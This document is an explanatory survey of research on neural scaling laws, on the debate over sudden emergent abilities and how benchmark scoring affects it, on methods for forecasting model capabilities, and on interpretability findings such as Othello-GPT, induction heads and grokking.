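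In a simplified example, the most common skill helps with one token in 10, and the skill ranked *k* helps *k*² times less often. Each skill lowers the loss by 3 nats on every token where it helps.

| Rank of skill | Helps with one token in | Fall in average loss when learned | Reducible loss left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.193 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.075 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 160 | 0.019 | 0.066 |
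| 8 | 640 | 0.0047 | 0.035 |
| 16 | 2,560 | 0.0012 | 0.018 |
| 32 | 10,240 | 0.0003 | 0.009 |

The last column includes the skills between the rows. For example, a model that has learned skill 4 has also learned skill 3. The model learns each skill in a sudden step, but the steps soon become too small to see. Further down the table, doubling the number of skills comes closer to halving the remaining loss, so the loss approaches a power law. Skill 32 is about as useful as the ability in the earlier calculation, and it barely affects the average.

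In general, if the frequency of skill *k* is proportional to 1 / k^(α+1), then the reducible loss after the network has learned *n* skills is roughly proportional to 1 / n^α. In the table, *α* is 1.

To connect this to model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of weights. A model twice as large then holds twice as many skills, so the loss falls with size according to the same exponent, *α*. For data, they assume that a model needs a certain number of examples of each skill. If it needs 100, learning skill 32 in the table takes about a million tokens and learning skill 64 about four million, so twice as many skills require four times as much data. In general, the exponent for data is *α* / (*α* + 1).

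*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this reasoning to derive a scaling law for developers who are running out of text. Training on the same documents again adds no examples of rare skills missing from those documents.

Michaud and colleagues point out that the model could also be used to forecast abilities. If someone could estimate how often a skill would help to predict the training text, they could estimate when a network would learn it. This frequency is hard to find because, while someone can count how often a word appears on the internet, they can't count how often a particular step of reasoning would help to predict the next word.

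### How well the quantization model has held up

Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on artificial data made up of 500 small tasks. In each task, the network had to decide whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Some tasks were much more common than others. The loss on each task stayed level and then dropped at its own time, while the average loss fell smoothly. But rare tasks took less time to learn than expected, so the exponent for training time was 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29.

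The evidence from language was weaker. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for seven models from the Pythia family. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it dropped at several. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on several skills, but gradual learning would produce much the same pattern.

They also tried to find the skills directly. If improving a model's prediction of two tokens requires similar changes to its weights, the model may be using the same skill for both. They grouped 10,000 tokens on this basis, and some groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Pythia's loss implied that the groups' sizes should fall with rank according to an exponent of −1.08, and the measured exponent was −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is compatible with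 the prediction and with many other values. The same method gave about −1.1 on the artificial data, where the true exponent was known to be −1.4.

Larger experiments have since supported the idea that smooth curves conceal steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights. For a typical token, the loss stayed high, fell quickly and levelled off. When they repeated a run from a different random start, the same tokens improved at about the same time. The number of tokens improving at any given time declined over training, roughly following a power law. The researchers closely reconstructed how fast the overall loss fell from these times and a single average shape for the drop.

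To test whether this knowledge was useful, they gave more weight to documents whose tokens were about to improve, and the loss on new text fell 11% faster. This is much stronger evidence than the original study had, but it is about tokens rather than skills. They fitted one S-shaped curve to each token, which captures its largest drop and misses smaller ones. They also did not show that depending on the same skill causes tokens to improve together.

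The evidence supports the assumption that skills are independent less well. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked how models from several families learned 91 simple tasks during training. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than its parts. If many skills depend on others, a skill's frequency alone does not determine when a model learns it.

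The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is encouraging for forecasting, but it held only when the researchers counted a task as learned at a fixed accuracy, not at a fraction of each model's best score. They could also estimate a model's progress on a combined task without testing it, but they used the model's results on similar tasks at the same point in training, so this was not a forecast of later training.

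Other researchers have proposed changes to the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, as it did on the artificial data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) describes a version in which networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

Another explanation does not assume separate skills. A network may store more features than it can keep apart, so the features interfere with one another, and a wider network reduces the interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a theory of this kind, which predicts that loss falls in proportion to 1 / width. Open language models gave an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. Two quite different theories can roughly match the measured exponents, so a match does not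 show which is right.

### Models of different sizes at the same perplexity

A small model late in training can have the same perplexity as a large model early in training. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, used this to test whether a model's size matters once its perplexity is known. They studied checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, of six OPT models that Meta had trained on the same data. The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion weights.

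At the same perplexity, the models made similar predictions and were improving on largely the same tokens. They also scored similarly on average across 74 multiple-choice tasks, each presented with two worked examples. In this family, a larger model mostly improved in the same way as a smaller one, but improved further.

Xia and colleagues searched for exceptions, texts that small models predict better than large ones. Replacing words with random tokens did not produce any, because larger models predicted even pure noise better. The researchers succeeded by generating text from the difference between a small model's predictions and a large one's. The results were mostly grammatical but made little sense, such as "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great." Early in training, the probability of such text rose in all the models. It later fell in the larger models but not in the smallest. Two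 models with the same perplexity can therefore still assign different probabilities to the same text.

Perplexity also gave some indication of when abilities appeared. On six tasks known for sudden improvement, accuracy rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8, while on 12 others it rose gradually. But Xia and colleagues found this threshold by looking at models that had already passed it, and it may not apply to models trained on other data. They say the learning curve of any one task remains hard to predict.

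## The dispute over sudden abilities, 2022 to 2026

On some tasks, models of several sizes score no better than guessing, but slightly larger models score much better. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether these jumps reflect real changes in the models or result from how people score the tests. They have also disagreed about whether anyone could forecast the jumps.

### Abilities that only large models had

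In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Extrapolating from the smaller models' flat scores would not have predicted the ability. They collected dozens of examples from published results. One was arithmetic, tested with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, as did versions of LaMDA, a family of Google models, with fewer than 68 billion.

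Another example was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or its training on next-word prediction might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, then beat chance without such a change, so greater scale was enough to overcome the apparent limit.

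The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data. Training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion weights perform worse and those with about 100 billion perform better. Other researchers soon used this training to improve a model with a different design and only 11 billion weights.

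### The scoring reply

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right is

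p × p × … × p = p¹⁰

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

The model improves a lot between the first two rows, but someone who scores only whole answers sees most of the progress between the last two. A small test can miss the early progress entirely. On a test of 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 0.1% has about a 90% chance of scoring zero.

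Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and changed only the score, counting how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer. With the new score, the jumps became steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance. But OpenAI offered only four model sizes at the time, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so the experiment could not show what happened in between.

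They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks with about 40 scores. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Jason Wei had listed there appeared under two of those scores. One required the answer to match exactly, and the other gave credit on a multiple-choice question only if the right option had the highest probability. With so many combinations of task, score and model family, a few jumps would probably also appear by chance.

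Schaeffer and colleagues also produced a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

### What the reply leaves standing

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones appear to be artefacts. They could not retest PaLM's result on Word in Context because Google had not made the model available.

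For many purposes, an answer is useful only if it is entirely correct. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. A program with one wrong token may not run. The jump from 11% to 60% in the table is a real change in what people can do with the model, even though its cause is gradual.

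Researchers also usually find the smooth score after the jump. To make a forecast, they would have to choose it beforehand and know how to convert it into the score that matters. The ten-token example has a formula for this, but nobody had such a formula for most tasks. By 2023, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that smooth scores could predict exact-match or multiple-choice results. In the 2022 study, cross-entropy loss on six tasks had improved in models that still scored near chance, but this did not show when the jump would come. On one of the tasks, turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss curve itself bent sharply.

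In defence of the reply, giving partial credit is natural, and researchers could agree on how to score it before training a model. The dispute also combined the separate questions of how sharp a change is and how predictable it is. A smooth curve can be impossible to forecast if its early part is nearly flat, while someone who knows the formula behind a sharp curve may forecast it easily.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

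In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 tests, whatever their size. Xia and colleagues had found something similar in a single family of models.

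On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then began to rise. Those four were the MMLU exam questions, a similar Chinese set, the GSM8K mathematics problems and a Chinese translation of them. Strikingly, the threshold was the same for exams and mathematics, but the four tests cover only two kinds of task.

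Du and colleagues then checked whether the scoring explained the threshold on the two sets of exam questions. One of their alternative scores was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to remove jumps from LaMDA's multiple-choice results. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Suppose a model knows nothing and puts all its confidence in one of four options. It scores 0 when it happens to be right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of

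¼ × 0 + ¾ × 2 = 1.5

If it instead gives each option a probability of 0.25, its score is

0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the Brier score improved before the threshold, but it was no better than the 0.75 a model would get by assigning every option equal probability. The probability that the models assigned to the right option also began to rise only at the threshold. This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring does not explain every jump, and part of LaMDA's smooth improvement may have come from becoming less overconfident.

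Developers cannot apply a threshold of 2.2 nats directly to other models, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites later work in which loss corresponded to ability across model designs and even tokenizers, as long as the training data stayed the same. A developer who changes the data may have to find the threshold again. Du and colleagues also found their threshold using models on both sides of it, so they explained the jump but did not forecast it.

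### From loss to a multiple-choice score

A model's multiple-choice score may not rise predictably even if its loss on the right answers falls predictably. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced the steps from loss to score. The model first gives the correct option a probability among everything it could write. The test then divides that probability by the total probability of the listed options. Finally, it takes the option with the largest share as the model's answer and marks it right or wrong.

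Here is how a model might improve at the first step and get the question wrong at the last:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong option | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Correct option's share | 50% | 40% |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The larger model's loss on the correct option is 0.69 nats lower, but the model has also learned to assign more probability to one of the wrong options, perhaps because people often make that mistake.

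Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured this effect in five families of models on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the model's result at each scoring step followed the amount of computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used only the probability of the correct option. The share fell to about 40% when they compared that probability with those of the other listed options, and it fell further when they marked answers right or wrong.

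The Brier score did not restore the lost correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A forecaster would also need to predict how those probabilities change with scale, which the researchers think may be possible. This result qualifies the 2023 paper's recommendation to use continuous scores for forecasting. Rylan Schaeffer was the first author of both papers.

### How often trends are regular

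In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. They found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) followed a simple formula that could be used to extend the trend from small models to larger ones. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, varied too much, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

Sudden improvement was only one of the five irregular patterns, so the figure does not mean that 61% of abilities are emergent. Some of the irregularity also came from the experiments. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends differed between the two. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study and followed a clean trend in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ,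 a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

Even the text used to measure loss could change which training data looked better. On a test of answering questions in conversation, one collection looked better when the researchers measured loss on web pages, and another when they measured it on computer code. A regular trend in one laboratory is therefore weak evidence that another will find the same trend.

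### The same training with different results

Most of these studies trained one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples, among other things. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

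At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers fairly well and one that could not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

Suppose that 20% of training runs produce an ability at one model size, 50% at the next and 80% at the largest. A laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 32% chance of seeing failure, failure and success, which looks like a threshold at the largest size. It has the same chance of seeing failure, success and success, which looks like a threshold at the middle size. Two laboratories could honestly report different thresholds for the same ability, and both would miss the gradual trend.

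The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by its highest loss on any single token, which changes continuously, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain them. There was also a real minimum size, since models with only one layer never managed the longer numbers, however wide they were. That minimum supports part of Wei and colleagues' view, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

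Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the researchers used the 500-million-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open model. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it further on mixtures of news articles and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, some runs scored near 0% and others scored 25% or more. Guessing would score about 25%. With the larger 1.5-billion-weight version, every run scored about 25% or higher.

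The models that scored near 0% did worse than guessing because they had not learned to answer in the required format. The experiment therefore shows that chance can affect whether a model learns a format, but it is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. It is also unclear how much full-scale training runs vary in this way.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists checks that strengthen a claim of emergence. The jump should persist when researchers change the scoring method or the prompt, and when they analyze easy and hard questions separately, since mixing them can create a false threshold. Researchers should also look for a new mechanism inside the network, as they have in work on grokking and induction heads. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest also checking whether the jump persists when the random seed changes.

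### Forecasting the score on a known test

A developer may care less about whether a jump is "real" than about whether anyone can predict it. Prediction is difficult mainly because scores of zero show no trend to extrapolate. Someone who has only three small models, all scoring zero, cannot tell whether the next model will score 0% or 50%.

Krajewski and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their formula for benchmark scores only to models that were already above chance. The formula worked for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The common two-stage method first predicts loss from computation and then predicts accuracy from loss. In their comparison, errors in its first stage carried over into the second, and its forecasts had errors about three times as large as the formula's, even though it sometimes fitted the smaller models better.

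The training data mattered too. Models trained only on web text stayed at chance in mathematics and programming, so the formula fitted to the original data mixture would have been useless for those subjects.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used the scores of about 100 public models instead of training new ones. Their method assumes that a few underlying capabilities account for most of the differences between models, and that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into those capabilities. For example, if one model needs twice as much computation as another to reach the same capabilities, the two should still do about equally well on other tasks. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that Ruan and colleagues could predict from smaller models.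 They could also predict from simpler benchmarks how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The method needs little computation, but it can be used only for tasks on which enough existing models have scores.

Another approach is to make weak models better at the task by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) did this with small models in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a smaller size than models that only receive a few examples in their prompt. The researchers varied the amount of fine-tuning, measured how this size changed, and estimated the size at which models without fine-tuning would begin to beat chance. They tested the method on four benchmarks where larger models had already shown the jump, and in some cases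 accurately predicted whether a model trained with up to four times the computation would have the ability.

Researchers can also let a model try many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

An ability too weak to notice in one attempt then becomes easy to measure. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to cover this:

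ln(−ln Q) = a + b ln C + c ln k + d ln C ln k

*Q* is the share of programming problems solved in at least one of *k* attempts, *C* is training computation, and the other letters are fitted constants. The last term allows for the possibility that extra attempts help stronger models more. They fitted the formula to smaller models with up to 32 attempts, and its predictions for the remaining data were off by 2.8 percentage points on average.

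Making many attempts can be expensive. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one attempt at a simulated cyberattack used by the UK's AI Security Institute costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, finding one success would cost about $30 million to $50 million. Whether a model succeeds at least once in many attempts is also a different measure from how often it succeeds in a single attempt. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models by whether they succeeded at least once in 50 attempts on a set of very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The ranking had almost nothing in common with one based on the models' average accuracy.

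A proxy, such as the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution, takes less compute to measure. Several projects in 2025 and 2026 used such proxies because they give a signal even for small models. But a proxy can improve for reasons unrelated to the score that matters. On the same exam questions, ranking the seven models by their loss on correct solutions did slightly worse than a random order. This was a hard test, because all seven had true accuracies between 1.7% and 3.0%.

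### Forecasting with hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues got a signal from small models by giving them part of the answer. In one version, the model sees the beginning of a correct solution, and in another it sees a solution with some words hidden. A third version adds a stronger model's scores for each possible next token to the weaker model's own scores. Researchers can vary the size of the hint, and accuracy rises smoothly as the hint grows.

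Suppose a small model needs to see half of the solution to get 50% of the problems right. A model trained with ten times the computation needs 30% of the solution, and one trained with a hundred times needs 10%. Each tenfold increase in computation shrinks the hint needed by a fifth of the full solution. If this continues, a model will need no hint half a step later on a logarithmic scale, at about 316 times the first model's computation. Hinted scores can reveal this trend even though all three models might score zero without hints.

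The formula that van Adrichem and colleagues fitted works in the same way. Apart from upper and lower limits on accuracy, it is

accuracy = σ(b₁C + b₂H + b₃)

*C* is the logarithm of the computation, *H* is the size of the hint, σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and the *b*'s are fitted constants. Setting *H* to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

They tried this on Delphi, a series of models trained for studying scaling. Using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ calculations, they forecast the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained with 1,000 times as many. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true figure, 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when fitted to models with up to a tenth of the large model's computation.

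Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, an ordinary curve fitted to two small models predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast made with hints was off by 3 points.

This is strong evidence that a jump on a known test can be predictable, but the best result required favourable conditions. It used a stronger model as a teacher, with the complete solution in the teacher's prompt, and three training runs at each of the smaller sizes. With only the original run at each size, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points, as one might expect if chance affects when a model learns a skill. All the large models already existed, so the researchers were testing a method on known results rather than publishing a forecast.

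### Abilities that nobody has thought to test

All of these methods begin with a particular test, so none can produce a list of the abilities a new model will have. Fine-tuning requires examples of the task, hints require worked solutions, and repeated attempts require a way to recognize success.

A developer could forecast a model's score on 1,000 benchmarks to within 1 point and still be surprised by an ability that none of them measures. Wei and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that language models acquire abilities nobody explicitly trained them to have, and that people probably do not know the full range of these abilities even in existing models. Changing how benchmarks are scored cannot solve this problem, because it does not reveal abilities that no benchmark tests.

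Between these two cases, developers may know which skills to watch for but not when they will appear. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, many involving abstract reasoning, on which even the largest models of the time did no better than chance, and called them prime candidates for future emergence. The quantization model might make it possible to forecast a skill without a test, but someone would still have to think of the skill first.

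Better models also make it harder to write the tests that forecasts need. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect it to become harder to find problems that the best models cannot already solve and that have verified, readable solutions. Open research problems have no known solutions from which to take hints.

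## What trained networks represent inside, 2022 to 2026

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a network to work out how it produces its output. Their work might reveal abilities that no benchmark tests. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper that expressed the hope that such work could explain unexpected behaviour, and perhaps even help people anticipate safety problems in models not yet built.

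What a network can do depends partly on what it learns from predicting its data. It might learn to model whatever produced the data, such as the game behind a list of moves, or it might learn many surface patterns that predict well but don't form a coherent whole.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity. Suppose a network processes restaurant reviews, and one of its layers holds 512 numbers for each review. Researchers record those numbers for 1,000 reviews, label each review with the restaurant's city, and train a probe to predict the city from the numbers alone. If the probe does well on new reviews, the layer contains information about the city.

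A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. A powerful probe may compute the answer itself from information that any network would pass on. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this danger to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found "brain activity" related to human emotions because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. Probes and several other methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, so an untrained network is a useful baseline.

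An intervention is a stronger test. Researchers change the network's internal activity and check whether the output changes as expected. Radford and colleagues did this when they fixed the value of their sentiment unit.

### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole board, which a list of moves does not show.

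Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million Othello games. They did not give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. Each of the 60 possible moves was a token, and nothing in the input indicated that A4 is next to A5. A computer had chosen the moves at random from the legal ones, so the network could learn which moves were legal but not which were good.

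After training, Othello-GPT's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorization, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that began with one particular move. That network's error rate on games that did begin with that move was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that could only take weighted sums of the network's numbers had an error rate of about 20%, not much better than on an untrained network. Adding a layer to the probe cut the error rate to 1.7%, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

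To find out whether Othello-GPT used this information, the researchers changed its internal numbers until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked about as well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model could not have been recalling those positions from training.

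*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the simple probe had failed because Li and colleagues used it to look for the wrong property, a disc's colour. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a simple probe can read this very accurately. To get the colour from this, one also has to know whose turn it is, because the discs of the player about to move are black on Black's turn and white on White's. No weighted sum of these two facts can give the colour, just as none can separate 00 and 11 from 01 and 10. Once the researchers knew the right property, they could change a disc's owner by adding a fixed list of numbers to the representation.

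Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout from all of them.

This is strong evidence that training on prediction alone can lead a network to represent something that is not directly present in its data. But Othello is a small domain with exact rules, and random games cover a wide variety of positions. When Li and colleagues trained the same kind of network on about 140,000 tournament games, its top prediction was illegal about 5% of the time, and the board state could be recovered less accurately with probes.

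### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a mechanism that forms abruptly during training in ordinary language models.

Suppose a novel introduces a Mrs Zelbrook, and the tokenizer splits her name into "Zel" and "brook". The next time "Zel" appears, "brook" will almost certainly follow, and a model can predict this even if the name never appeared in its training data. It does so with two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. A head in an early layer adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the numbers at "brook" include a record of "Zel". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, gives most weight to positions whose record matches the current token. When the current token is the second "Zel", the head gives most weight to the earlier "brook" and raises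 the probability that "brook" comes next.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats. It then rose quickly to about 0.4 nats as induction heads formed. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump. Single-layer models, which have no later layer to hold the induction head, did not change this way.

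The change did not coincide with any scheduled adjustment to training, and it also occurred on a different dataset. The researchers compared the model's predictions for individual tokens in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel before and after the change. Afterward, the model was better at predicting repeated sequences and worse where a repeated token was followed by something different from the first time, which is what copying would produce.

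In small models, removing induction heads removed much of the in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the two appear together. Induction heads clearly explain copying, but it's less clear how much they contribute to harder cases, such as working out from two examples that a word should be reversed.

A likely reason for the suddenness is that each head is much less useful without the other. Training gets little guidance until both have begun to form, and after that each improvement in one makes the other more useful.

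### Grokking

In 2022 Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported a strange effect, which they called grokking. They trained small transformers on part of an arithmetic table and tested them on the rest. One network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but needed close to a million to do as well on the examples it hadn't seen. For most of that time, it appeared to have memorized the training examples without learning any arithmetic.

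Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. In their task the count started again at 113, so 55 + 71 gave 13, which is 126 − 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

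The network had learned to add by rotation. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, or 2 o'clock. The network first represents each number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets the speed of rotation. It then multiplies these values together to get the angle of the sum:

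cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer *c* the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is 1 when *c* is correct. For 55 + 71 with *k* = 1, the correct answer, 13, scores 1 and the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. With *k* = 52, the score for 14 is −0.97. The network used five different speeds and added up the scores, so only the correct answer scored highly on all of them.

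Nobody had given the network any trigonometry. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This favoured the trigonometric method, because memorizing thousands of separate sums takes larger weights than using one method that works for all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes experiments that support this explanation. For example, researchers used it to predict correctly that a network that has learned the general method will go back to memorizing if it is then trained on too few examples.

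Once Nanda, Chan and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could track its growth during training. One of their measures kept only the algorithm's five frequencies in the network's calculation, and another removed only those five. Both measures changed steadily well before the network's performance on new sums improved. The network memorized its examples in about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, and the general method grew over the next 8,000. During that time, the memorized answers still interfered with the general method on new sums. The loss on new sums fell sharply only when weight decay removed the memorized answers.

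In grokking, therefore, the network's internals changed gradually but the new ability appeared suddenly. All-or-nothing scoring is the suspected cause of many other jumps, but it cannot explain this one, because the loss on new sums also fell abruptly.

### Good predictions without a coherent map

Other networks predict well without a coherent model of what lies behind their data. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always gave a legal next turn. But when two routes ended at the same junction, the models often treated them differently, even though the same streets were available from there. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' predictions included streets that do not exist, some of which passed over other streets.

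The mistakes mattered when a journey was disrupted. When the researchers forced a detour at about 1% of the turns, one model's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A model trained on random wandering handled detours better than models trained on efficient routes. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random games passed the researchers' tests of coherence, while one trained on tournament games failed. Random data include many unusual situations that are mostly missing from efficient routes and expert games.

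In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, but the formulas they recovered looked nothing like this and differed from one group of solar systems to another.

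Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them, so one can predict an orbit without knowing about forces. Training on positions rewards a network for any rule that gives the right positions. The network had not learned the law of gravity, though the experiment does not rule out that it had learned something else general.

In 2025, Kumar and colleagues found another case where a network's output was good but its internal structure was disordered. They compared pairs of small networks that drew the same picture, such as a skull. One network in each pair came from a website where people had bred pictures over many generations by choosing among random variations. The researchers trained the other directly to reproduce the picture. Changing one weight in the bred skull network could open or close the mouth. Similar changes to the trained network tended to distort the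 picture in ways that made no sense.

Each of those networks had to learn only one picture, so it gained little from representing mouths separately from eyes. A language model trains on billions of passages, so it benefits more from reusing features. These experiments are evidence that good predictions do not guarantee a coherent internal model, but they can't show how often large language models lack one.

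### Whether different networks converge

If networks learn about the world rather than accidents of their training, different networks should come to represent things in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this is happening, even between networks trained on text and those trained on images. They called their proposal the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

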